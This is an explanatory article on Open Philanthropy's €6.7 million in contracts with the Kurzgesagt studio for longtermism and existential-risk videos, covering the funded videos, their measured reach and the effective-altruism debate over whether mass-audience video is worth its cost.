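# Open Philanthropy's funding of Kurzgesagt's videos on longtermism and existential risk

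## The studio, the funder and the three contracts, 2021 to 2023

Kurzgesagt is a design studio in Munich, best known for the animated science videos on its YouTube channel. Between December 2021 and May 2023, the American grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, awarded the studio three contracts worth about €6.7 million in total. The money was for videos on effective altruism and humanity's long-run future, translations of older videos, and short clips on platforms such as TikTok.

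### The studio

Philipp Dettmer started the channel in his free time in July 2013, shortly after graduating from Munich University of Applied Sciences. Its name is German for "in a nutshell". The first video explained evolution, and Steve Taylor has narrated the English videos from the beginning. After ten years, the channel had grown into a company of about seventy people. The English channel now has about 25 million subscribers, and sister channels carry some of the videos in German, Spanish, French, Portuguese, Arabic, Hindi, Japanese and Korean.

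In *A little about us*, Kurzgesagt says its mission is to make science and humanism appealing to as many people as possible. It also says it is optimistic enough to think that "a utopian future is possible". A funder interested in the far future would not have had to persuade the studio to cover it.

Kurzgesagt, a private company owned by Dettmer, was already making videos on commission when Open Philanthropy paid it for videos on topics the funder cared about. The Gates Foundation had commissioned one as early as 2015. On *Let's create together!*, its page for prospective partners, the studio offers videos to anyone who wants to raise awareness of a topic, and sponsored endcards (short advertisements at the end of a video) to firms with something to sell.

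### The funder and its ideas

Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, which researches and recommends charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Tuna and Moskovitz have remained its main funders. On 18 November 2025 it renamed itself Coefficient Giving and said it had helped the couple give away over $4 billion (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

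Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good with a given amount of money or time. Many people in it hold some form of longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. If humanity lasts a very long time, most of the people who will ever live have not yet been born, and longtermists think their interests should weigh heavily in what we do now.

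That makes existential risks especially important to longtermists. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Open Philanthropy also uses the broader term "global catastrophic risk", which its *Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building* describes as a risk that could endanger billions of people. A pandemic that killed a billion people would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one if civilisation recovered. People can want to prevent such a pandemic without being longtermists.

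### The contracts

The earliest award was a two-year contract of €2,413,800 in December 2021. Open Philanthropy's *Kurzgesagt* page on video creation and translation says the contract was for videos "on topics relevant to effective altruism and improving humanity's long-run future". Kurzgesagt also planned to use the money to translate existing videos into other languages. The page's description doesn't limit the translations to videos on these topics, so some of the money may well have paid for translating ordinary science videos.

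The largest of the three contracts, €2,658,344 for short-form video on platforms like TikTok and YouTube Shorts, came in March 2022. It is less closely tied to the funder's interests, since Open Philanthropy says on its *Kurzgesagt* page on short-form video only that "some of this content" will feature effective altruism and the long-run future.

The May 2023 contract, for €1,600,000, returned to the original purpose. Open Philanthropy described it in the same terms as the video work of December 2021, but did not mention translation or the contract's length.

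| Award | Euros | US dollars at conversion | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | 2,413,800 | 2,649,936 or 2,855,224 | Videos on effective altruism and the long-run future; translation of existing videos |
| March 2022 | 2,658,344 | about 2,978,000 | Short-form video, some of it on these topics |
| May 2023 | 1,600,000 | about 1,700,000 | Videos on effective altruism and the long-run future |
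| Total | 6,672,144 | about 7.3 or 7.5 million | |

The total covers more than longtermist videos. The two contracts for videos on these topics come to €4,013,800, including translation, and an unknown part of the short-form money also went to these topics. Some accounts count only the March 2022 award, which leaves out about three-fifths of the money.

Open Philanthropy has published two dollar values for the December 2021 contract, $2,649,936 in one copy of the page and $2,855,224 in another, each labelled as the value at the time of conversion. The euro sum is the same in both, so the gap of about $205,000 comes entirely from the exchange rate, which is roughly $1.10 to the euro in the first copy and $1.18 in the second. It is unclear which figure is older, and Open Philanthropy does not explain the change in either copy. The euro amounts are therefore safer to use.

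Some sources wrongly put the March 2022 contract at €2.97 million. The contract was worth $2.97 million, so the euro figure overstates it by more than €300,000.

The published total for these three contracts is €6.7 million, but Kurzgesagt could have received more. In Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, the funder commits to listing the vast majority of its grants but says only that it "may" publish information about contracts, so a fourth contract could exist without appearing in the database. The funder also stopped writing summaries for most grants in mid-2025, so a later award might appear with no description of its purpose.

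### Contracts and grants

All three awards were legally contractor agreements, in which one party pays a fee and the other must do a piece of work in return. A grant is closer to a gift. The funder supports a project because it thinks the project is worthwhile, usually with conditions on how the recipient spends the money.

Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes how the funder currently makes grants in ordinary cases. A staff member, called the grant investigator, finds a possible recipient, looks into the project for one to three months (longer for complex or multi-year commitments) and makes the case to senior colleagues. If they agree, the organisation generally recommends the grant to a separate body, such as the Good Ventures Foundation or the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which does its own legal checks before paying. Most recipients then don't have to submit formal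 written reports, though for-profit companies typically do.

Kurzgesagt's status as a company would not in itself have prevented Open Philanthropy from making it a grant instead, since Coefficient Giving lists for-profit companies among the recipients it can support when a project fits a charitable purpose. Open Philanthropy has funded videos through both grants and contracts. In January 2022, a month after the first Kurzgesagt award, it recommended a grant of $2,320,000 to Should We Studio for animated videos introducing viewers to effective altruism. It also records a grant of €2,740,000 to Rational Animations, a YouTube channel that covers AI risk among other topics. Open Philanthropy's *Gaëtan Selle videos about longtermism* describes a $50,000 contract for videos in French. Open Philanthropy most likely chose contracts for Kurzgesagt because the studio already had a business in commissioned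 videos, but it has given no reason on the contracts' pages.

Each of those pages ends with a notice that Open Philanthropy typically does not publish pages for contractor agreements but occasionally does. The notice is standard text, since Open Philanthropy also attached it to a contract of about $22,400 with Big Picture, a Japanese government affairs consultancy. Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages* states that the organisation sometimes publishes contracts with "grant-like" purposes, such as research on a priority topic, and leaves out other contracts. By that rule, it regarded the Kurzgesagt work as something like a grant, even though the agreements were contracts.

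Open Philanthropy chose to publish descriptions of the contracts, but each is only a few sentences long. They contain no argument that the videos were worth the money, no list of videos and no targets. They also include no evaluation, although by May 2023 Open Philanthropy was paying for a third round and presumably had some view of how the earlier work had gone. The descriptions leave out how the December 2021 money was divided between new videos and translations, and what the contracts specified about scripts.

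Part of the explanation is how Open Philanthropy produced such pages. Its communications team drafted the text, the investigator approved it, and the recipient sometimes had a chance to suggest corrections. Kurzgesagt's staff reviewed the page for the December 2021 contract before publication. This procedure is suited to producing short, accurate notices. In *Why we don't write in detail about every grant*, Open Philanthropy acknowledged that the amount it shares varies by grant, but maintained that funders should ideally publish their reasoning and results so that outsiders can learn from them and criticise them. The Kurzgesagt pages fall well short of that ideal.

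### The programme behind the awards

Claire Zabel, who led a small Open Philanthropy team that worked to build up the longtermist part of effective altruism, was the investigator for the December 2021 contract. The programme was once called "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)" and later Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building. It is now a fund that, according to Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities*, supports work on such risks outside the organisation's dedicated AI and biosecurity funds.

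Open Philanthropy published no reasoning for the contracts, so the programme's general statements are the best guide to what it wanted from them. Claire Zabel gave the fullest in March 2022, in *Update from Open Philanthropy's Longtermist EA Movement-Building team*. She explained that her team aimed to enlarge and support the pool of people able to work on longtermist priorities, such as reducing existential risk, and did not try to make progress on those priorities directly. Open Philanthropy later described the aim as increasing the number of people who try to prevent catastrophic events, with a special focus on biosecurity and advanced AI.

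This aim is fairly specific. By the programme's own standard, the videos succeed if some viewers go on to work on these risks or help those who do. A public-information campaign succeeds if a large audience learns something, but millions of people could enjoy one of these videos without the programme achieving its aim.

Open Philanthropy had raised the idea of paying YouTube creators before the first contract. In July 2021, Asya Bergal and Claire Zabel (2021), in *Open Philanthropy is seeking proposals for outreach projects*, invited applications for programmes for promising young people and for projects to bring "high-quality, nuanced content" about the long-term future to large numbers of people. Their first hypothetical example of a project for large audiences was a collaboration with high-profile YouTube creators on longtermist topics. They reasoned that different creators have different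 audiences, which makes it easier to reach the kinds of people who tend to become interested. They also encouraged content in major languages other than English and were open to projects with annual budgets in the millions.

All of this fits the Kurzgesagt contracts closely, but it is unclear whether they came out of the call. Open Philanthropy noted on its pages for Should We Studio and Gaëtan Selle that it had sought applications for the funding. The Kurzgesagt pages have no such note, so Kurzgesagt may have received the money by a different route.

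Bergal and Zabel cited a survey as evidence that content could change careers. It covered about 200 people who Open Philanthropy's advisers thought had the potential to do good longtermist work. On average, respondents first encountered effective altruism or similar ideas at 20, and thought 16 would have been the best age to do so. The writings of the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Peter Singer and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky ranked among the ten biggest influences on their careers. When asked what outreach would attract people like themselves, 8% gave answers implying that simple exposure to the ideas would be enough.

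The survey offers only weak support for funding a general-audience video channel. It covered people who had already shown promise in the field, so it doesn't measure how many others came across the same ideas and moved on. The top influences were bodies of serious written work. Bergal and Zabel thought that, for many people, spreading existing works with a strong record might achieve more per unit of effort than creating new ones. They also warned that careless presentation could alienate otherwise sympathetic people.

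Money was not the main constraint at the time. Zabel reported that her team had committed about $17 million in 2019, $26 million in 2020 and $60 million in 2021, and had passed $65 million for 2022 by early March. The December 2021 contract was therefore less than 5% of the team's commitments for that year. Open Philanthropy as a whole committed about $450 million in 2021, according to its recruitment notice *Generalist and Longtermist Grants Associates*.

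Zabel considered the time of capable people who shared the movement's aims to be the scarce resource. In most cases, her team had come to put "time-effectiveness" ahead of cost-effectiveness, accepting higher costs to save those people's time. It also spent less time than before evaluating proposals. A contract with Kurzgesagt fits this approach, since the studio had its own writers, animators and audience. Zabel listed YouTube videos, translation, and the marketing of good existing content among the areas where she could imagine spending tens of millions of dollars more.

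Zabel also worried that grantmakers could fall into what she called measurability bias, favouring projects with impressive numbers. One of her examples was "sponsoring very popular content". She thought such projects could crowd out more targeted work with exceptionally promising people, which her team tended to favour slightly when it was "at our most reflective". She added that popular content could also have a large impact. She did not mention Kurzgesagt in the passage, which she published in the same month as the largest of the three Kurzgesagt awards.

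## The funded videos and their reach

Kurzgesagt released "The Last Human – A Glimpse Into The Far Future" on 28 June 2022. It is the earliest Kurzgesagt video known to credit Open Philanthropy as a funder, and the only one with published figures on what viewers did after watching. The studio also credited Open Philanthropy on at least two later videos, one on engineered viruses and one on smallpox.

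### "The Last Human"

The video lasts twelve and a half minutes and mostly estimates numbers of people. The narrator starts with the widespread feeling that humanity's end is near, and says that every generation has expected to witness the apocalypse. He then asks when the last human will be born and how many people there will ever be. He warns viewers to take the estimates with "a gigantic grain of salt", according to Coconote's transcript, *The Future of Humanity*.

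Kurzgesagt starts with the about 117 billion people who have lived over the last 200,000 years. Of these, 109 billion have died, so roughly 7% of all the humans who ever lived are alive now. For the future, it assumes that births stay at 125 million a year, the UN's projection for around 2100. The total then depends on how long humanity lasts and how far it spreads.

Suppose humans never leave Earth. A typical mammal species survives for about a million years, which would leave humanity another 800,000. On its source page for the video, Kurzgesagt sets out the sum:

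800,000 years × 125 million births a year = 100 trillion people

That is about 850 times the number who have ever lived, and it would make everyone alive today only 0.008% of all humans. If humanity lasted ten million years, like the longest-lasting mammal species, 1.2 quadrillion people would still be to come. The narrator adds that Earth should stay habitable for about 500 million years but gives no total for that case. The same birth rate would produce more than 60 quadrillion people over that time.

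A civilisation spread across the solar system could support far more people than Earth alone, and would be harder to wipe out because a catastrophe would have to reach everyone. If people settled 100 billion stars for 10 billion years, with 100 million births a year at each star, about 10^29 people would live. The video's highest figure, 10^42 people, comes from dividing all the energy in a galaxy by the energy an average person needs.

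Each of these numbers assumes that humanity survives that long, and Kurzgesagt doesn't estimate how likely that is. The constant birth rate is also generous for the scenarios on Earth. The studio's source page cites a UN projection of just under two births per woman by 2100, which is slightly too few to keep a population stable, and the narrator concedes that birth rates probably won't hold steady. The main point still holds, because even if the 100 trillion figure were a hundred times too high, future people would outnumber everyone who has lived so far by more than eight to one.

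The narrator concludes that what we do now matters for all the people who do not exist yet. He calls the unborn the largest and most disenfranchised group of people, and warns that if we ruin the present, many of them may never exist. This is a standard argument for longtermism, though he uses neither that word nor "effective altruism". The argument depends on a claim he doesn't defend, that it is bad if possible people never exist. Philosophers disagree about this claim, and someone who rejects it could still want to prevent a catastrophe for the sake of the people it would kill.

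People who work on such questions provided much of the expertise behind the script. Kurzgesagt thanks Toby Newberry and Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, then a leading centre of longtermist research, and Korbinian Rüger, an ethics researcher in Munich. It cites the philosopher Toby Ord's book on existential risk, *The Precipice*, for the lifespan of mammal species.

The video contains little about how humanity might end. The narrator mentions nuclear weapons, asteroids, climate change and diseases that travel across the globe in days. He adds nearby supernovae and gamma-ray bursts as threats to a civilisation that has left Earth. He does not mention AI or engineered viruses, although the programme focused especially on advanced AI and biosecurity.

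He also recommends no particular way of reducing these risks. Viewers who wanted one had to follow a link in the description to 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on careers that do good. An early description of Kurzgesagt's *The Last Human* (2022) presented the link as a way to learn about longtermism and how to help future generations. A copy of the page from May 2025 shows that the studio later replaced this with a sentence about the "surprising moral implications" of the future's potential size. Nothing else in the video directly served the programme's aim of getting more people to work on these risks.

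### "Is Civilization on the Brink of Collapse?"

Seven weeks later, on 16 August 2022, Kurzgesagt released *Is civilization on the brink of collapse?* William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and a co-founder of effective altruism, worked on it with the studio. His book on longtermism, *What We Owe the Future*, came out the same day.

According to the transcript on VoiceTube, the narrator starts with Rome and says that civilisations last 340 years on average. A collapse today could be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could never industrialise again, but he thinks recovery is likely. The Black Death killed about a tenth of the world's population, and no disaster since has clearly been worse, yet Europe's population recovered within two centuries.

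The narrator then considers a disaster that kills 99% of people. About 80 million would remain, and since the world has a billion agricultural workers, many survivors would know how to grow food. They would still have modern high-yield crops and much of the knowledge in the world's 2.6 million libraries. Fuel would be a harder problem, because the Industrial Revolution ran on easily reached coal. He therefore wants people to leave the remaining easy coal in the ground as insurance, which would also limit climate change.

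This video deals more with specific dangers than "The Last Human" does. The narrator discusses nuclear winter and engineered viruses that could be as contagious as the coronavirus and as deadly as Ebola. He mentions AI only at the end, when he promotes MacAskill's book and its argument that the risks from AI and synthetic biology are at least as grave as those from climate change. He also names and explains effective altruism, and tells viewers that the book rates everyday choices like recycling well below their choice of career and where they donate.

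The video description copied in Lifeboat Foundation's *Is Civilization on the Brink of Collapse?* (2022) names MacAskill as the sponsor, so the video doesn't belong on a list of those credited to Open Philanthropy. Its content still fits the purpose of Open Philanthropy's contracts at least as well as that of "The Last Human" did.

### Which videos Open Philanthropy paid for

Without a list from Open Philanthropy of the videos it funded, Kurzgesagt's credits are the best guide. In "The Last Human", the narrator says that Open Philanthropy is supporting the launch of new language channels, and the studio states on its web page *The Last Human on Earth* that Open Philanthropy sponsored the video.

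"The Most Dangerous Weapon Is Not Nuclear", from 2023, also has a credit. Its subject is biotechnology. As Video Highlight's *The Most Dangerous Weapon Is Not Nuclear* summarises it, the tools for altering viruses are getting cheaper while genetic data on dangerous ones is easy to find online, so someone could create a highly lethal virus on purpose or through negligence. Kurzgesagt presents a plan in three parts:

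- **Delay:** treat knowledge of dangerous viruses as hazardous, restrict access to dangerous DNA and track who orders it.
- **Detect:** run virus detectors in population centres to catch an outbreak early.
- **Destroy:** use filters and special ultraviolet lamps to remove viruses before they spread, and develop vaccines faster.

Of the videos with a credit, this one comes closest to the programme's aim. It covers one of the programme's two priority risks, explains what people can do about it and ends by recommending an 80,000 Hours guide to careers in reducing biological risks.

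The smallpox video, "The (Second) Deadliest Virus", is closer to the channel's usual science videos. TheTVDB's *The (Second) Deadliest Virus* (2023) dates it to 8 August 2023. The video explains how the virus overwhelms the immune system and how vaccination eradicated the disease by 1980, and ends by reminding viewers that new diseases could come from jungles, markets or laboratories. The description in Video Highlight's *The (Second) Deadliest Virus* credits Open Philanthropy and links to a smallpox video by Rational Animations, another channel the funder supported. The video came out about three months after the third contract, but the credit doesn't specify which contract paid for it.

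Open Philanthropy probably also funded a fourth video, "What Happens AFTER Nuclear War?" Some websites that collect video descriptions show the same credit under that title, but these copies are unreliable and mix material from several channels.

None of these videos covers advanced AI, the programme's other priority. Kurzgesagt made a video on the subject, *A.I. – Humanity's Final Invention?* (2024), but its sponsor was Brilliant, a company that sells online courses. The video belongs with those Open Philanthropy did not fund, because there is no credit or other sign of the funder's involvement.

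| Video | Released | Funding credit | Views |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Human | 28 June 2022 | Open Philanthropy | 13.9 million (May 2025) |
| The Most Dangerous Weapon Is Not Nuclear | 2023 | Open Philanthropy | 5.7 million (early 2025) |
| The (Second) Deadliest Virus | 8 August 2023 | Open Philanthropy | – |
| What Happens AFTER Nuclear War? | – | Probably Open Philanthropy | – |
| Is Civilization on the Brink of Collapse? | 16 August 2022 | William MacAskill | 1.2 million (first day) |
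| A.I. – Humanity's Final Invention? | 6 August 2024 | Brilliant | 8.3 million (early 2025) |

### Translations and short clips

Kurzgesagt announced channels in Arabic, Brazilian Portuguese, French, Hindi, Japanese and Korean at the end of "The Last Human". The narrator said some of the new languages were underserved because translating into them was unprofitable, and hoped the channels would attract enough viewers to run for many years. The studio now advertises an audience of more than 25 million people in nine languages across all its channels and social media.

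That figure doesn't separate the new channels from the old ones, so it can't show how many people the translation money reached. The translations also make it harder to decide which videos count as funded, because a video with a different sponsor, or none, could have reached viewers in Hindi or Korean through a channel that Open Philanthropy helped to launch.

The short clips are even harder to trace. The list of the studio's social media accounts under "The Last Human" doesn't include TikTok, but TikTok comes first in the lists under the two 2023 videos. That would be expected if the March 2022 contract helped the studio expand to TikTok, but it doesn't prove that it did. Kurzgesagt publishes sources for its TikTok clips, but the sources for *Polio is Back (Polio 2)* don't show who paid for it. That clip uses case counts from 2025, and by then Kurzgesagt also had a grant from the Gates Foundation.

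### Views

Kurzgesagt's "The Last Human" (2022) had 4.2 million views within six days of its release. It had reached 12.3 million by April 2024, according to a copy of the video's page, then about 13.6 million by early 2025 and 13,859,945 by May 2025. Almost a third of the total came in the first week, but the video was still gaining more than 100,000 views a month in its third year.

The biotechnology video had 5.7 million views by early 2025, fewer than two other Kurzgesagt videos of about the same age, which had 7.4 million and 8.3 million. The AI video had reached 8.3 million after only seven months.

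View counts leave out people who learned about the ideas second-hand. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, recommended "The Last Human" on Twitter the day it came out. The entertainment site Nerdist also covered the video in *How to Make a Difference for the Last Human*, which included the 7% and 0.008% figures and the argument about responsibility to future generations.

### Clicks and sign-ups

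The only published results other than view counts come from 80,000 Hours. On 4 July 2022, six days after the release, a commenter with access to the charity's statistics posted the figures in an EA Forum discussion of the video. By then the video had 4.2 million views. The link had brought 3,134 people to the charity's article on longtermism, and 85 of them had subscribed to its newsletter.

The click-through rate was therefore about 0.07%, or one click for every 1,340 views. The newsletter gained about one subscriber for every 49,000 views.

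The commenter gave the sign-up rate as 2.24%, but 85 sign-ups from 3,134 visitors is 2.7%. A rate of 2.24% would need about 3,800 visitors. Perhaps the charity's software counted visits in one place and people in the other, but the comment contains no explanation. Both rates are below the site's average of 4.2%, so people who came from the video were less likely to subscribe than usual visitors. At the average rate, about 130 of them would have signed up.

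If the first week's rates had held, the 13.9 million views by May 2025 would have produced about 10,300 clicks and 280 subscribers. These estimates are rough because people who watch in the first days are often regular followers of the channel, who may be more or less likely to click than someone who finds the video two years later.

These counts could understate the video's effect. They leave out viewers who searched for longtermism a month later, who were more receptive to effective altruism at university because of the video, or who read the article and acted on it without subscribing. Someone who watched three times also adds three views but would probably click once at most, so the share of viewers who clicked must be higher than the share of views that led to a click. The counts could also overstate the effect, since a newsletter subscriber may never change careers and some of the 85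 might have found 80,000 Hours anyway.

YouTube comments give some evidence of changed attitudes, but fans write most of them, so they can't show what a typical viewer took away. Nearly all of the 19 viewer comments in the April 2024 copy of the page are enthusiastic. One viewer wrote that many people have learned to think more humans means more problems, and welcomed the opposite view. Another felt motivated by Kurzgesagt's work to contribute to science. Three quoted the narrator's line about humans going from worshipping the moon to walking on it, but only one quoted his warning that people may never exist if we ruin the present.

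A survey that asked people where they first heard of effective altruism would be better evidence. The one Bergal and Zabel cited predates the contracts, so it can't reflect any effect of the funded videos. Its respondents first encountered the ideas at an average age of 20. A viewer who was 16 when "The Last Human" came out reached that age only in 2026, so any effect on the careers of the youngest viewers would barely have begun to show.

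## Was mass-audience video worth paying for? The debate among effective altruists

On the EA Forum, the movement's public discussion site, most people who commented on "The Last Human" in the summer of 2022 were delighted with it. Commenters were less enthusiastic about "Is Civilization on the Brink of Collapse?" that August. William MacAskill, not Open Philanthropy, sponsored the second video, but forum members discussed the two together.

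### The forum threads

Supporters were struck by how friendly the YouTube audience was. One, who mostly saw hostile reactions to effective altruism from outsiders, was surprised to find so little sneering. Another expected millions of people to learn about the ideas from this one video, and many thousands to be inspired by them. Someone also suggested that effective altruists take jobs at Kurzgesagt, partly to steer the studio and partly to learn how it made longtermism seem uncontroversial.

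The friendly comments are weaker evidence than they first appeared. YouTube puts popular comments at the top, and a forum member who sorted them by date found a smaller share of very positive ones. Some of the enthusiastic commenters had already taken an introductory course on effective altruism or read MacAskill's earlier book, *Doing Good Better*, so the video hadn't introduced them to these ideas.

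The main complaint about "The Last Human" was the absence of AI, which one commenter called "the elephant in the room". Someone replied that mentioning AI might have spoiled the optimistic mood. If that is right, the video was warmly received partly because the studio avoided a subject the funder especially wanted people to work on.

The forum member who posted the August video objected that AI came up only in the promotion for MacAskill's book. He liked the focus on concrete risks, but thought the video gave nuclear war and climate change the same weight as engineered pandemics. He also found it too reassuring. His main takeaway was that civilisation would recover from almost anything, and he wondered whether a gloomier video would have led more people to act.

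Another member read the top YouTube comments and found them mostly critical. Viewers complained that the narrator never answered the question in the title, ignored the collapse of the Bronze Age civilisations and said little about places outside Europe. Some called the video sponsored publicity for the book. Others thought both videos focused on hypothetical future people and neglected those suffering now.

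The most useful report came from someone who watched the August video with friends who had never heard of longtermism. The friends took away that civilisations have collapsed before, that ours would probably recover, and that we should stop burning coal, though they already believed the last point because of climate change. They were confused about what longtermism was and how it related to effective altruism. An essay by MacAskill in the *New York Times* cleared this up and made them much keener to read his book. This was one small group, but nobody else in either thread described checking what newcomers had understood.

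### Reach and fidelity

Behind these reactions is a disagreement about how ideas spread. The case for mass-audience video has roughly four premises:

1. Few people have heard of longtermism, and many more would like it if they had.
2. A short video can convey enough of the idea to interest them.
3. Some of those viewers will look further and eventually do useful work.
4. A simplified version does the other viewers, and the movement, no harm.

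Sceptics can accept the first premise and still reject the conclusion. Their best-known argument comes from *The fidelity model of spreading ideas* (Vaughan, 2017), written for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the movement's main conferences. Fidelity means how accurately an idea is passed on. Vaughan's main example is "earning to give", the idea that some people can do the most good by taking a well-paid job and donating much of the salary. MacAskill defended it with many qualifications in a 15-page philosophy paper, but newspapers reduced it to headlines such as "Join Wall Street. Save the world."

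Vaughan judges a medium by how many ideas it has room for, how much nuance it allows, whether its audience is open to changing its mind, and whether the speaker can adjust the message in response. A long conversation does well on all four criteria, a political argument on Twitter does badly, and a Kurzgesagt video falls somewhere in between. The studio has time to explain one or two ideas with some care to an audience that is relaxed and already trusts it, but it can't respond to a confused viewer until the next video.

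The argument against the fourth premise relies on a model by the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, which separates how much people know about the movement from how favourably they view it. Someone who first hears a crude version of its ideas may dismiss them and be harder to interest later, so reaching more people now could mean that fewer eventually join. The Centre for Effective Altruism therefore moved away from mass media and towards books, podcasts and in-person meetings.

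Vaughan had some telling headlines but no count of the people those headlines had put off, so the size of this harm is unknown. The harm also varies by idea. Vaughan later added that some misunderstandings matter less than others, and that effective giving, or donating to the charities that do the most good, was fairly safe to spread. Longtermism is probably riskier, because viewers can easily conclude that its supporters care more about imaginary people than living ones, and some YouTube commenters concluded something similar.

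*Why we're getting the fidelity model wrong*, a campaigner's reply to Vaughan, argues that people will discuss effective altruism online whether or not its organisations take part, so staying silent leaves others to define it. The campaigner, who has more than six years' experience of using social media for social change, is writing about official social media accounts and has more sympathy for Vaughan's doubts about mass media. The argument still has some force here because longtermist researchers contributed to both videos and so had more influence over them than they have over a newspaper headline.

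The friends' confusion is relevant to the second premise, because it suggests that a well-made video can hold people's attention without getting its central idea across. On the third premise, only 2% of men and 0.4% of women in the 2024 EA Survey had first heard of effective altruism through a video other than a TED talk. Many respondents joined long before 2022, so these figures reveal little about Kurzgesagt in particular, but they do suggest that video had not yet become a major route into the movement.

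### Counting viewer-minutes

In September 2025, Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen tried to measure how much AI safety videos achieve for their cost. They wanted a public, adjustable estimate like those GiveWell makes for global health charities. They scored specialist channels and podcasts, so there is no score for Kurzgesagt, but the method works for any video:

score = (views × length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm) ÷ cost in dollars

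The first three terms give viewer-minutes, and the other three are quality weights:

- **Qa, the audience:** 1 for a person picked at random from the whole world, and higher for people with more influence, money or relevant talent.
- **Qf, the fidelity of the message:** 1 for the average AI safety video by Robert Miles, a British YouTuber. If two minutes of another video are worth one of his, its weight is 0.5.
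- **Qm, the alignment of the message:** from 1, for exactly what the evaluator wants people to hear, down to −1 for the opposite.

Costs include unpaid work, valued at a market rate, and are net of income from advertising and sponsorship. By this measure, good channels produced about 150 to 300 quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar.

The data were shaky. Abramovitch assumed that people watch 33% of a video when its creator hadn't sent him figures. Michaël Trazzi, who makes AI safety videos and clips, said the estimate for his TikTok clips was ten times too low. Miles thought his own cost-effectiveness was at least 12 times higher than stated, because the estimate overstated his funding and left out his appearances on another channel. With errors this large, the difference between scores of 150 and 300 doesn't mean much.

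The weights affect the scores just as much. Abramovitch gave Trazzi's YouTube channel a combined weight of 0.2, while Trazzi's own estimate was 2.7, which would multiply the score by more than 13. Miles got an audience weight of 12, three times that of Rational Animations, partly because everyone Abramovitch asked named him first. Abramovitch asked about 50 people, mostly at two social settings in San Francisco, and acknowledged that this biased the sample towards people already close to AI safety. He and Chen encouraged readers to use their own weights, which is sensible, but it means that a score depends partly on the evaluator's opinions.

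An even more basic objection is that people can watch a video without acting on it. A commenter compared counting viewer-minutes to counting the bednets a charity hands out instead of the malaria cases it prevents. In *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, Trazzi (2025) described a video by Siliconversations, a small channel, that urged people to email their political representatives about AI using a tool from the campaign group ControlAI. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, a rate of at least 2.5%. Rational Animations also worked with ControlAI, on a video with 1.4 million views, but Trazzi understood from both groups that it had produced far fewer emails.

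Trazzi credits the difference to Siliconversations devoting the entire video to the request. "The Last Human" had only a link in the description, and about 0.07% of early views led to a click. Open Philanthropy's programme aimed to get people to change careers, while an email takes seconds, so it would be unfair to value Kurzgesagt's video at a small fraction of the other one. Trazzi also warns that a video may be the first step in a career change that takes years. Clicks and viewer-minutes would not measure that effect.

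Before-and-after surveys could at least show whether viewers changed their minds. The Existential Risk Observatory, which informs the public about such risks, used them to test its own media work and found that about 22% of people were lastingly persuaded that AI is an existential risk. No comparable result exists for the Kurzgesagt videos.

### A rough estimate for "The Last Human"

The unweighted part of the method is easy to apply to "The Last Human", using its view count from early 2025 and Abramovitch's default for the share watched:

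13.6 million views × 12.5 minutes × 33% = about 56 million viewer-minutes

If we charge the entire December 2021 contract to this one video, Open Philanthropy's figure of $2,649,936 gives about 21 viewer-minutes per dollar, and the other published conversion gives 20. If people watched 40% of the video, which is plausible for one this short, the result would be about 26.

This is a minimum, because the contract ran for two years and also paid for translations and other videos. The true figure could be many times higher. Kurzgesagt said in 2021 that it spent around 1,200 hours on each video. If an hour of the studio's work cost $100, which is only a guess, the video would have cost $120,000 and produced about 470 viewer-minutes per dollar. The estimate depends almost entirely on how much of the contract we attribute to this video.

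The figure is also a minimum only for what the money bought, not for the difference it made. If Kurzgesagt would have made a similar video anyway, Open Philanthropy's contribution was smaller than the figure implies.

The figure of 21 is not directly comparable to the specialist channels' 150 to 300, because those scores include the quality weights. The right weights for "The Last Human" depend on the evaluator's goals. Someone who cares only about AI safety might give its message a weight near zero, while someone who wants people to care about future generations might choose a weight close to 1. The costs differ too, because the specialists' figures cover their own videos and subtract their income, whereas the contract price covers a bundle of work.

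Abramovitch and Chen's estimates for buying attention are a better comparison because they are unweighted. Paying people the average global income to watch videos would buy about 10 viewer-minutes per dollar, and promoting existing videos on YouTube would buy about 8. Even if the whole contract is counted as its cost, "The Last Human" got about twice as many viewer-minutes per dollar.

### Commissioning a channel or building one

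Open Philanthropy could also have put the money into a new channel. It had been supporting one, Rational Animations, since November 2021, though when "The Last Human" came out, a forum member thought the funder had not yet tried anything similar. Its first two grants to the channel totalled $285,000, and it added $1,000,000 in May 2023 and a larger grant in February 2024.

The size of the last grant is uncertain. Good Ventures' *Rational Animations — Video Animation Costs (2024)* lists it as $1,495,355, but Open Philanthropy's *Rational Animations — Video Animation Costs* lists $2,980,355. The difference is exactly $1,485,000, so Open Philanthropy may have topped up the grant and updated only its own page. With the higher figure, Open Philanthropy's support comes to about $4.3 million, close to the $4.4 million total funding that Rational Animations reported to Abramovitch.

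The charity 80,000 Hours built the other new channel, AI in Context, which launched in July 2025 with a documentary-style video about AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. Its second video was about the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Messinger (2025) published the videos' results and costs, including staff time, in *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos*.

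| Video or channel | Cost counted | Views per dollar | Viewer-minutes per dollar (unweighted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Last Human" | Whole first contract, $2.65 million | 5 | 21 |
| Rational Animations | Whole channel | 5 | – |
| AI in Context, first video | About $160,000 | 56 | 525 |
| AI in Context, second video | About $174,000 | 16 | 145 |

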